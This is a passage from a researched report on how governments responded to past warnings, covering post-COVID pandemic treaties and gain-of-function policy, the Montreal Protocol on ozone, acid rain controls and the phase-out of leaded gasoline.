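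More recent work also emphasizes general institutions over pandemic plans. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a study of 20 countries for *The Lancet*. New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan fared better than most, which the study attributes to universal health care, social protection and trust in institutions. People who could not afford to stop working, or had no spare room to isolate in, caught the virus no matter how good the official plan was.

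### Did COVID-19 itself work as a warning?

COVID-19 was a far larger warning than any before it. Cullinan reports seven million official deaths and 28 million excess deaths, the latter figure including deaths that nobody attributed to the virus. If warning shots reliably led to preparation, COVID-19 should have led to it.

Governments strengthened the rules after COVID-19. In 2024 WHO's members agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations, which created a "pandemic emergency" alert level. The amendments took effect in September 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, though the United States rejected them. In May 2025 WHO's members also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. It covers prevention, research and the sharing of vaccines.

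The agreement is still not in force because negotiators have not finished its most contentious part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to make tests and vaccines, and the countries where outbreaks start want a guaranteed share of the products in return. The same dispute arose around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the matter for influenza in 2011 but not for other diseases.

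Under the 2025 agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators have yet to settle who must sign up and on what terms. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, and want manufacturers to sign a contract before they gain access. Countries with large drug industries worry that such conditions would slow research in an emergency. Even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was still open in September 2026, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

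News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without a deal, though both chairs reported good progress in November. Governments missed a first deadline in May 2026 and now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Even if everything goes to plan, the main treaty response to COVID-19 will come more than seven years after the virus emerged.

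The United States will probably not be part of it. President Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later and removed the organization's largest government donor. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. An alliance of health groups found few measurable commitments or deadlines in the text. In a July draft from the United Nations (2026), governments described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

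### Money and vaccines since the pandemic

According to the UN declaration, the world spends an estimated $15 billion a year too little on preparing for pandemics. In 2022, after COVID-19 struck, governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. In February 2026 the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, which covers only about 3 percent of one year's gap. Meanwhile, health and aid budgets are shrinking (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*).

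The United States has also cut funding for mRNA vaccines, the纟technology that worked best against COVID-19. In 2025 the health department canceled contracts worth more than $700 million with Moderna for mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other influenza viruses with pandemic potential. In August it began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that older methods, which use whole viruses, hold up better as a virus mutates. Most vaccine researchers disagree, pointing out that COVID-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and that manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other kind. CEPI, which governments created after an earlier epidemic, later agreed to pay up to $54 million toward the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, partly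 making up for the US cuts.

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested the world's readiness in 2026. Only the West African epidemic was larger. According to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*, 3,924 people had died by late September, and laboratories had confirmed 8,116 cases. The virus belongs to the Bundibugyo species, which scientists identified in Uganda in 2007. The Ebola vaccine that came out of the West African epidemic protects against a different species, and no vaccine is licensed for Bundibugyo. Governments and companies had prepared for the most familiar version of the threat, as Britain had with its influenza plans.

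Governments have started to rebuild some of what they cut. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes US efforts to revive biological defenses, out of fear that AI could help people carry out attacks. But in September 2026, eight years after the first office closed, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still called on the president to restore White House biodefense capacity.

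### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, in August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used gain-of-function research as their main example of a missed warning. This research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species, usually to learn which natural viruses might become dangerous. They argued that even a small chance that such work had caused COVID-19 should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, and that little would have been lost because the work has produced little benefit. Yet the research continued "largely unfettered", and the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had made the subject more partisan.

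The best counterevidence came 11 months later, on July 20, 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognize and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Earlier US policies had paused or reviewed such experiments, including a funding pause from 2014 to 2017. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health described the new policy as the first explicit prohibition.

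The policy weakens the claim that governments ignored this warning, but it has large gaps. It covers only research at institutions that receive federal money, and fully banning privately funded work would require a new law. It also does not bind other countries. Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, and they were more concerned about the lack of international coordination, which remains. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The projects NIH has flagged stay paused until it sets its own requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

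Scientists disagree about whether the ban makes anyone safer. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is typical, the policy is stopping much research that could never have started a pandemic.

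The same administration banned this research, left WHO and cut mRNA vaccines, so it did respond to COVID-19, but it drew different lessons from the pandemic than most public health experts did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar after an AI disaster. They recall that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to. A large shock can lead to drastic action even when people disagree about its cause, but the action may depend more on what those in power already believed than on what experts had warned about.

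## Why did the warning about the ozone layer lead to a treaty that worked?

Countries acted on the ozone warning in time to prevent a global disaster, though not the hole that still opens over Antarctica each spring. About 20 years passed between the first credible warning and controls strong enough to reverse the damage. The treaty succeeded because the chemicals were cheap to replace, few companies made them, and the treaty's designers let members quickly tighten its weak initial limits.

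### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometers up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn, poison people or react with many other substances. Because they react with so little, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

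In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule. It can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another chemical neutralizes it. The main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them.

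DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and then argued for more than a decade that the evidence fell short. But in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American use. Other propellants were cheap, and many shoppers had already switched away from CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but CFC use in cooling, foam and cleaning kept growing, and by the late 1980s world production was back near its 1974 peak.

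Meanwhile the warning seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. The European Community, whose producers exported CFCs, opposed the deep cuts that the United States and the Nordic countries wanted. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments therefore agreed only to cooperate on research and keep talking.

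Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that the loss occurs because winds circling Antarctica trap very cold air, in which clouds form high in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine and bromine into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

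On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze production and use of the main CFCs and to halve both by 1999. The treaty took effect in January 1989, 15 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. In London in 1990, members decided to end production and use of CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund for poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

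The treaty needed the later meetings to work. Under the 1987 limits, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising through the 21st century. Atmospheric scientists project a lasting decline only with the Copenhagen changes, which took effect in 1993 and 1994. Measures that matched the threat therefore came about 20 years after the warning.

### How the treaty works

The protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, and counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Inspectors can check those quantities at a small number of factories and ports, but could never have checked the leaks from hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

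The treaty let governments begin in 1987 with cuts they could accept and strengthen them as the science and the substitutes improved. Expert panels review both at least every four years. If members fail to reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical already in the treaty, they can do it by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical does require ratification.

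Trade rules gave reluctant countries a reason to join. From 1990, members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped selling CFCs to those countries too. They also restricted imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member made the outside market smaller. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules held the treaty together because, once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining, and companies gained little by moving factories to a non-member. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable rule.

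Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The Multilateral Fund, created in London, pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It was given $160 million for its first three years, with a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

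The same design could handle a problem the protocol's negotiators had not planned for. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 members have ratified the amendment, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Rich countries began their cuts in 2019, most developing countries froze their use in 2024, and a last group will do so in 2028. If countries keep to the schedule, they will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

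### What the treaty achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the old chemicals are still in the air. Their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. Ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

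The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

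The treaty's effect is better judged against what would have happened without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, simulated an atmosphere in which unregulated ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated atmosphere lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

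The treaty can't be credited with preventing all of that, because the simulation assumes that people would have kept making CFCs for decades as the ozone layer failed, and governments would surely have acted at some point. But CFCs last so long that a ban in 2040 would have left several generations with the damage. The gases also trap heat. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), by the environmental advocacy group IGSD, cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that controlling them will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century. That estimate also uses a baseline of unchecked growth, which the assessment calls extreme.

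Some ozone was lost before anyone could have prevented it. Model simulations in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* show a clear loss in the upper stratosphere between 1950 and 1964, at least ten years before the warning. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that average ozone worldwide is still about 2 percent lower than before CFCs damaged it, and that exhaust from a growing launch industry could slow its recovery. By the earlier definitions, governments used the warning about the ozone layer's collapse and partly used the warning about its thinning.

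### Cheating and loopholes

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government cracked down on illegal producers within about a year, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. The treaty had failed to deter the cheating, but independent scientists detected it in time for the government to act.

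They could do so only because the monitoring stations were in the right place. Few stations cover other regions, so nobody has confidently traced the rest of the increase. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also asked for more analysis and voluntary data sharing by countries in response to an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas.

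A larger problem is legal emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The treaty exempts these feedstocks because its designers assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical leak at 3.6 percent of production. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to the trade publication Refindustry's report on the same study. If leaks continue at this rate, they could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The treaty lets governments respond quickly to new evidence, but members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to IISD.

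### Was it the shock of the hole?

Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty's negotiators relied on forecasts of slow global depletion. He rejected the popular explanation that the discovery of the hole frightened governments into acting. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, and some suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle, so negotiators set it aside. The decisive aircraft measurements over Antarctica were still under way when delegates met in Montreal, and scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing. If Benedick is right, governments agreed to the treaty to prevent a forecast harm that nobody had yet clearly observed.

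In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argues that delegates had the ozone hole in mind even though they could leave it off the agenda. It had been in the news for over a year, and it showed that the reassuring models of 1984 had failed to predict a large loss of ozone. Litfin's view fits the sequence of events better than a strict reading of Benedick's. Governments deadlocked over controls in early 1985 but agreed on a 50 percent cut in 1987, and the forecasts had not become alarming enough to explain the change on their own.

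The evidence that the shock of the ozone hole influenced policy is stronger after 1987. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The hole probably helped produce the first treaty, and it certainly helped turn that treaty's 50 percent cut into a ban.

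### Few producers, and substitutes in view

Fewer than 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs brought in around 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. A company can survive giving up such a small share of its revenue, particularly if it expects to sell the replacement at a higher price. Some historians conclude that DuPont supported a treaty because it was ahead of its European rivals in developing substitutes.

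But the substitutes were not ready. DuPont had largely stopped work on them around 1981, when the new Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate and nobody would pay more for a chemical that did the same job. It resumed work in 1986 and said substitutes could reach the market in about five years if regulation created demand. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits much of the later progress to the treaty's technical panels, on which industry engineers compared what was feasible and kept finding that faster cuts were possible. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them. So companies developed most substitutes because of the limits, although the limits would have been much harder to pass if chemists had seen no prospect of finding substitutes.

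American producers also feared being regulated alone. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act if it could reasonably expect harm to the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. In 1984 an environmental group sued the agency for failing to do so. From 1986 the US industry supported an international limit on growth, partly because a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too.

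### The costs and benefits of acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a simpler explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007): the United States expected to gain enormously from the ozone treaty and to lose from the Kyoto climate treaty. He compared the EPA's estimates for ozone with William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's estimates for Kyoto.

| Action | Expected benefit to the United States | Expected cost to the United States |
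|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries taking part | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Most of the estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the figures depend on distant forecasts. But even if EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. Countries facing an international problem are usually tempted to let others pay, but the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had no reason to wait. Partly because of these estimates, economists in an administration that disliked regulation came to support controls. When Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly proposed hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty in 1987,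 the press mocked the idea and President Reagan backed strong controls.

The Kyoto row is less reliable because it rests on a kind of climate modeling that economists have since revised in ways that support much stronger action. It also treats Kyoto as an end in itself, although the first Montreal limits were inadequate too and were valuable mainly because members could build on them. Still, replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, which supplied more than 80 percent of the world's energy.

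Sunstein's comparison explains why the United States wanted a treaty better than it explains the timing. Cutting CFCs would also have been a bargain in 1980, when EPA proposed a limit and then let it drop. A good deal for the United States also doesn't explain why Europe gave way or why China and India joined. The costs made success possible, but the ozone hole and the threat of regulation explain much of the timing, and the trade rules and the fund explain why so many countries joined.

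### Luck and preparation

Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than expected.

Some of the advantages governments had were luck. Few companies made CFCs, and the chemicals were a small part of the economy. The harm included cancer, which voters already feared, and light-skinned people in rich countries faced the greatest risk of it. The most dramatic damage appeared over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, so it alarmed the public before it had hurt many people. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could easily have built its products around bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen thought its use would have caused an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, in the 1970s,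 perhaps before chemists understood the cause.

Other advantages took years of work. The UN Environment Programme had brought scientists and officials together on ozone since 1977, which led to the Vienna Convention and gave governments somewhere to negotiate when the hole appeared. American legislators had already told the EPA not to wait for proof before acting. Negotiators wrote a treaty they could strengthen without starting again, and kept the expert panels running to tell them when to do it.

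British scientists discovered the ozone hole through measurements they had taken at Halley Bay since the 1950s as routine atmospheric research, with no reason to expect a hole. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software marked them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British team published.

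## What happened to the warnings about acid rain, leaded gasoline and asteroids?

By the earlier definitions, governments used the warning about large asteroids and partly used the warnings about acid rain and leaded gasoline. European countries agreed to binding cuts in the pollution behind acid rain about 18 years after a credible warning. The United States took almost 50 years to start removing lead from gasoline, and most of the people harmed by the lead were born during that delay.

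| | Acid rain | Leaded gasoline in the United States | Asteroids over one kilometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1967 | 1925 | 1980 |
| First binding action | 1985 treaty, 1990 US law | 1973 | None, but NASA adopted a goal in 1998 |
| Most of the hazard gone | About 2010 | 1986 | 2011 |
| Cost | $0.5–2 billion a year in the United States | About $600 million in 1986 | A few million dollars a year |
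| Harm meanwhile | Dead lakes, damaged forests, early deaths from fine particles | Harmful childhood exposure for about half of adults alive in 2015 | None |

### Acid rain

Coal and oil contain sulfur. When power plants burn them, the sulfur leaves the chimney as sulfur dioxide (SO2), turns into sulfuric acid in the air and comes down in rain and snow, often in another country. The acid washes aluminum out of the soil and into lakes, where it kills fish. The acid also strips the soil of calcium that trees need.

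In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén accused Europe's nations of "insidious chemical warfare" in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. He showed that rain and lakes had become more acidic over the previous decade and blamed sulfur dioxide from across Europe. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces much of the evidence to a network that another Swedish scientist had started in 1947 to learn how much fertilizer crops receive from rain. The ozone measurements at Halley Bay were also originally made for a different purpose.

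Others had noticed acid rain before Odén. The chemist Robert Angus Smith described it around Manchester in 1852. In the 1950s and early 1960s the ecologist Eville Gorham worked out much of what causes it and what it does to lakes, and he later recalled that the response was a "thundering silence". Counting from Gorham's work would add about ten years to the response lag. Odén's work is the more usual starting point because it showed that the pollution crossed borders, which made it a problem for governments.

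Sweden raised the matter within weeks at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Other members thought sulfur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would fix. They agreed to look into it only after the Swedish delegate pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had traveled between continents. Taller chimneys made acid rain worse. American utilities built more than 400 of them to meet local air standards, and the wind carried the sulfur tens or hundreds of miles before it fell.

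Eleven countries then spent several years measuring where the sulfur went. Their scientists drew up tables, nicknamed "blame matrices", that estimated how much of each country's pollution came from each of the others. The results, published in 1977, led to a 1979 convention on air pollution across borders. The convention set up permanent cooperation but required no specific cuts. In 1985, a smaller group of countries promised to cut SO2 by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993.

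Dying forests had changed the politics in between. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulfur was ruining forest soils, and newspapers printed many pictures of bare trees. More than 40,000 hectares of forest died in the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, during the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains*. West Germany acted almost at once, even though the alarm was often exaggerated outside the Ore Mountains and researchers struggled to show that acid alone was to blame.

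Europe's SO2 emissions have fallen by at least 80 percent since their peak, but not only because of policy. Emissions in Eastern Europe barely fell until communist industry collapsed around 1990.

### Ten years of research in the United States

The United States took longer to act. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research program on acid rain, and the government agreed to negotiate a treaty with Canada. In *Acid Deposition*, Riordan, an EPA scientist who took part in the talks, describes how they broke down in 1982. Both countries' scientists accepted that sulfur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these to thousands of lakes that nobody had sampled. The Americans refused, because researchers had mostly studied places where they already knew there was a problem.

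Canada and the United States disagreed about a safe limit for sulfate deposition. Canada proposed 20 kilograms per hectare per year, since its scientists had found no acidic lakes below that level. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes had turned acidic at 10 kilograms, and preferred to estimate how many lakes would be damaged at each of several levels. The American approach would have given politicians more information but taken much longer.

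President Reagan and congressmen from states that mined high-sulfur coal used the uncertainty to argue for delay. They said new controls might cost $4 billion a year for as long as 20 years, and assumed that widespread new damage was unlikely within the next five to ten years. Riordan objects that scientists could never have settled how much a country should pay to save a lake by sampling more lakes. Even Drew Lewis, whom Reagan had appointed to work on the dispute with Canada, said "we don't need to research it to death", according to a 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Acid Rain*.

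The research program's yearly budget grew to $85.6 million by 1987, and it produced the first proper survey of American lakes. Yet it had little influence on how far Congress cut emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that in 1990 nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different targets. Politicians instead chose a target in a way they could have used in 1982, by picking the point just before further cuts became much more expensive and seeking a number big enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfill a campaign promise by President George H. W. Bush.

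### The market for sulfur permits

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and divided the total into permits, each for one ton. A plant that could cut a ton for $100 had a reason to cut more than required and sell the spare permit to a plant that would otherwise have spent $400. Plants could also save permits for later years. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and owners paid $2,000 for every ton they emitted without a permit. The system covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000.

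Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of SO2 in 1990, 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010. Later rules and a shift away from coal cut emissions further, but they have recently risen. Reilly reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026) that coal plants emitted 705,000 tons in 2025, 18 percent more than in 2024. Experts blame rising electricity demand, partly from data centers. The 2025 total is still less than a twentieth of what power plants emitted in 1990.

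The cuts were much cheaper than the government had expected. In 1990 the EPA put the program's cost at $6.1 billion. By 1998, with a few years of real data, an industry research group and an independent think tank put it at $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion, according to Chan, Stavins and colleagues in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (2012). Trading saved somewhere between 15 and 90 percent compared with rigid rules, depending on which rules one assumes as the alternative. Much of the remaining savings was luck. Congress had deregulated the railroads years earlier, so trains could carry low-sulfur coal cheaply from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants, and many plants switched coal instead of installing expensive equipment to clean their smoke.

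People who favor regulation often cite this case to show that forecasts exaggerate costs. They are broadly right about this case, but some popular accounts overstate the gap by comparing the forecast cost of cutting the last, most expensive ton with the actual average cost per ton.

The forecasts of the benefits were even less accurate. Some studies in 1990 estimated that the benefits would about equal the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefit comes from people breathing fewer fine sulfate particles, and most of the evidence that these particles kill people appeared after the law passed. In the 1980s, then, politicians were weighing the cost of controls against damage to lakes and trees, and the warning, though correct, greatly understated the harm,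 since the same pollution was doing far more damage to people's health.

Lakes and soils have recovered much more slowly than the air. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* reports that sulfate deposited by rain in the United States fell by more than 70 percent between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022. The number of monitored lakes and streams receiving more acid than they can safely absorb fell by 81 percent. But soil regains the calcium it lost to acid rain mainly as rock weathers, which takes decades or longer.

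*Declining acidic deposition begins reversal of forest-soil acidification* (Lawrence, Hazlett and colleagues, 2015) reports on 27 sites in the northeastern United States and eastern Canada, resampled after 8 to 24 years. The surface soil had begun to improve. In deeper soil, the share of storage capacity filled by calcium and similar nutrients had fallen at a third of the sites and risen at none. *Have sustained acidic deposition decreases led to increased calcium availability* (Lawrence, Siemion and colleagues, 2021) reports the first small gains in deeper soil, in seven Adirondack watersheds. In a model of one Czech forest, from *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification*, the share filled by these nutrients falls from 19 percent in 1850 to 6 percent in 2018 and recovers to only 7 percent by 2050. Measured by emissions, most of the hazard was gone by about 2010,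 but some of the harm will last beyond the lifetimes of everyone who took part in the debate.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from "knocking", in which fuel burns at the wrong moment and wastes power (Michigan Public, 2021). Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and tetraethyl lead was worse than most forms because it passes through the skin. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinating and becoming violent. By the end of 1925, at least 15 workers had died at the plants that made the additive.

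New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and the manufacturer suspended sales. At a government conference in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson argued that the main danger was exhaust, not the deaths in the factories. He predicted that exhaust would poison the public so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent seven months examining 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked the government to keep studying the question.

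The government didn't do so, and for the next 40 years most research on the health effects of leaded gasoline came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body is natural and does no harm below a fairly high threshold. His measurements were often careful, but nearly all of them came from people who already lived with industrial lead. Kehoe's view prevailed because critics had to prove harm and had no money to look for it. Tobacco and oil companies also paid for research that helped them delay regulation.

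The geochemist Clair Patterson came to the problem by accident while using lead to work out the age of the Earth, because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating the samples. In a 1965 paper, Patterson concluded that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have. Patterson explained that the levels Kehoe had shown to be normal were not therefore natural or safe. Later work suggests an even larger difference. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level at 0.016 micrograms per deciliter of blood, about a two-hundredth of the level at which American health officials now act.

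### How the United States removed the lead

The EPA issued its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973. A federal appeals court upheld them in 1976, ruling that the agency could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of harm. Health was only part of the reason for the limits. Carmakers planned to meet new smog rules with catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so new cars would have needed unleaded fuel even if lead had been harmless to people.

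National blood tests then strengthened the medical case. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in gasoline lead. This suggested that gasoline contributed much more to blood lead than most experts had believed. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead in gasoline by about 90 percent within a year. It estimated the cost at about $600 million in 1986 and the benefits at almost $8 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults. Congress's full ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

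The rules helped reduce the amount of lead in children's blood. In the late 1970s, almost 80 percent of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. *Lead Exposures in U.S. Children, 2008* reports that the share had fallen to 1.6 percent by 1999–2002. Bans on lead in house paint, water pipes and food cans also contributed.

The last reductions in lead exposure probably did more good than the first. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which children lost an estimated 7.4 IQ points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms, but only another 2.5 points as it rose from 10 to 30. Most of the damage would therefore have remained if a government had stopped after halving exposure.

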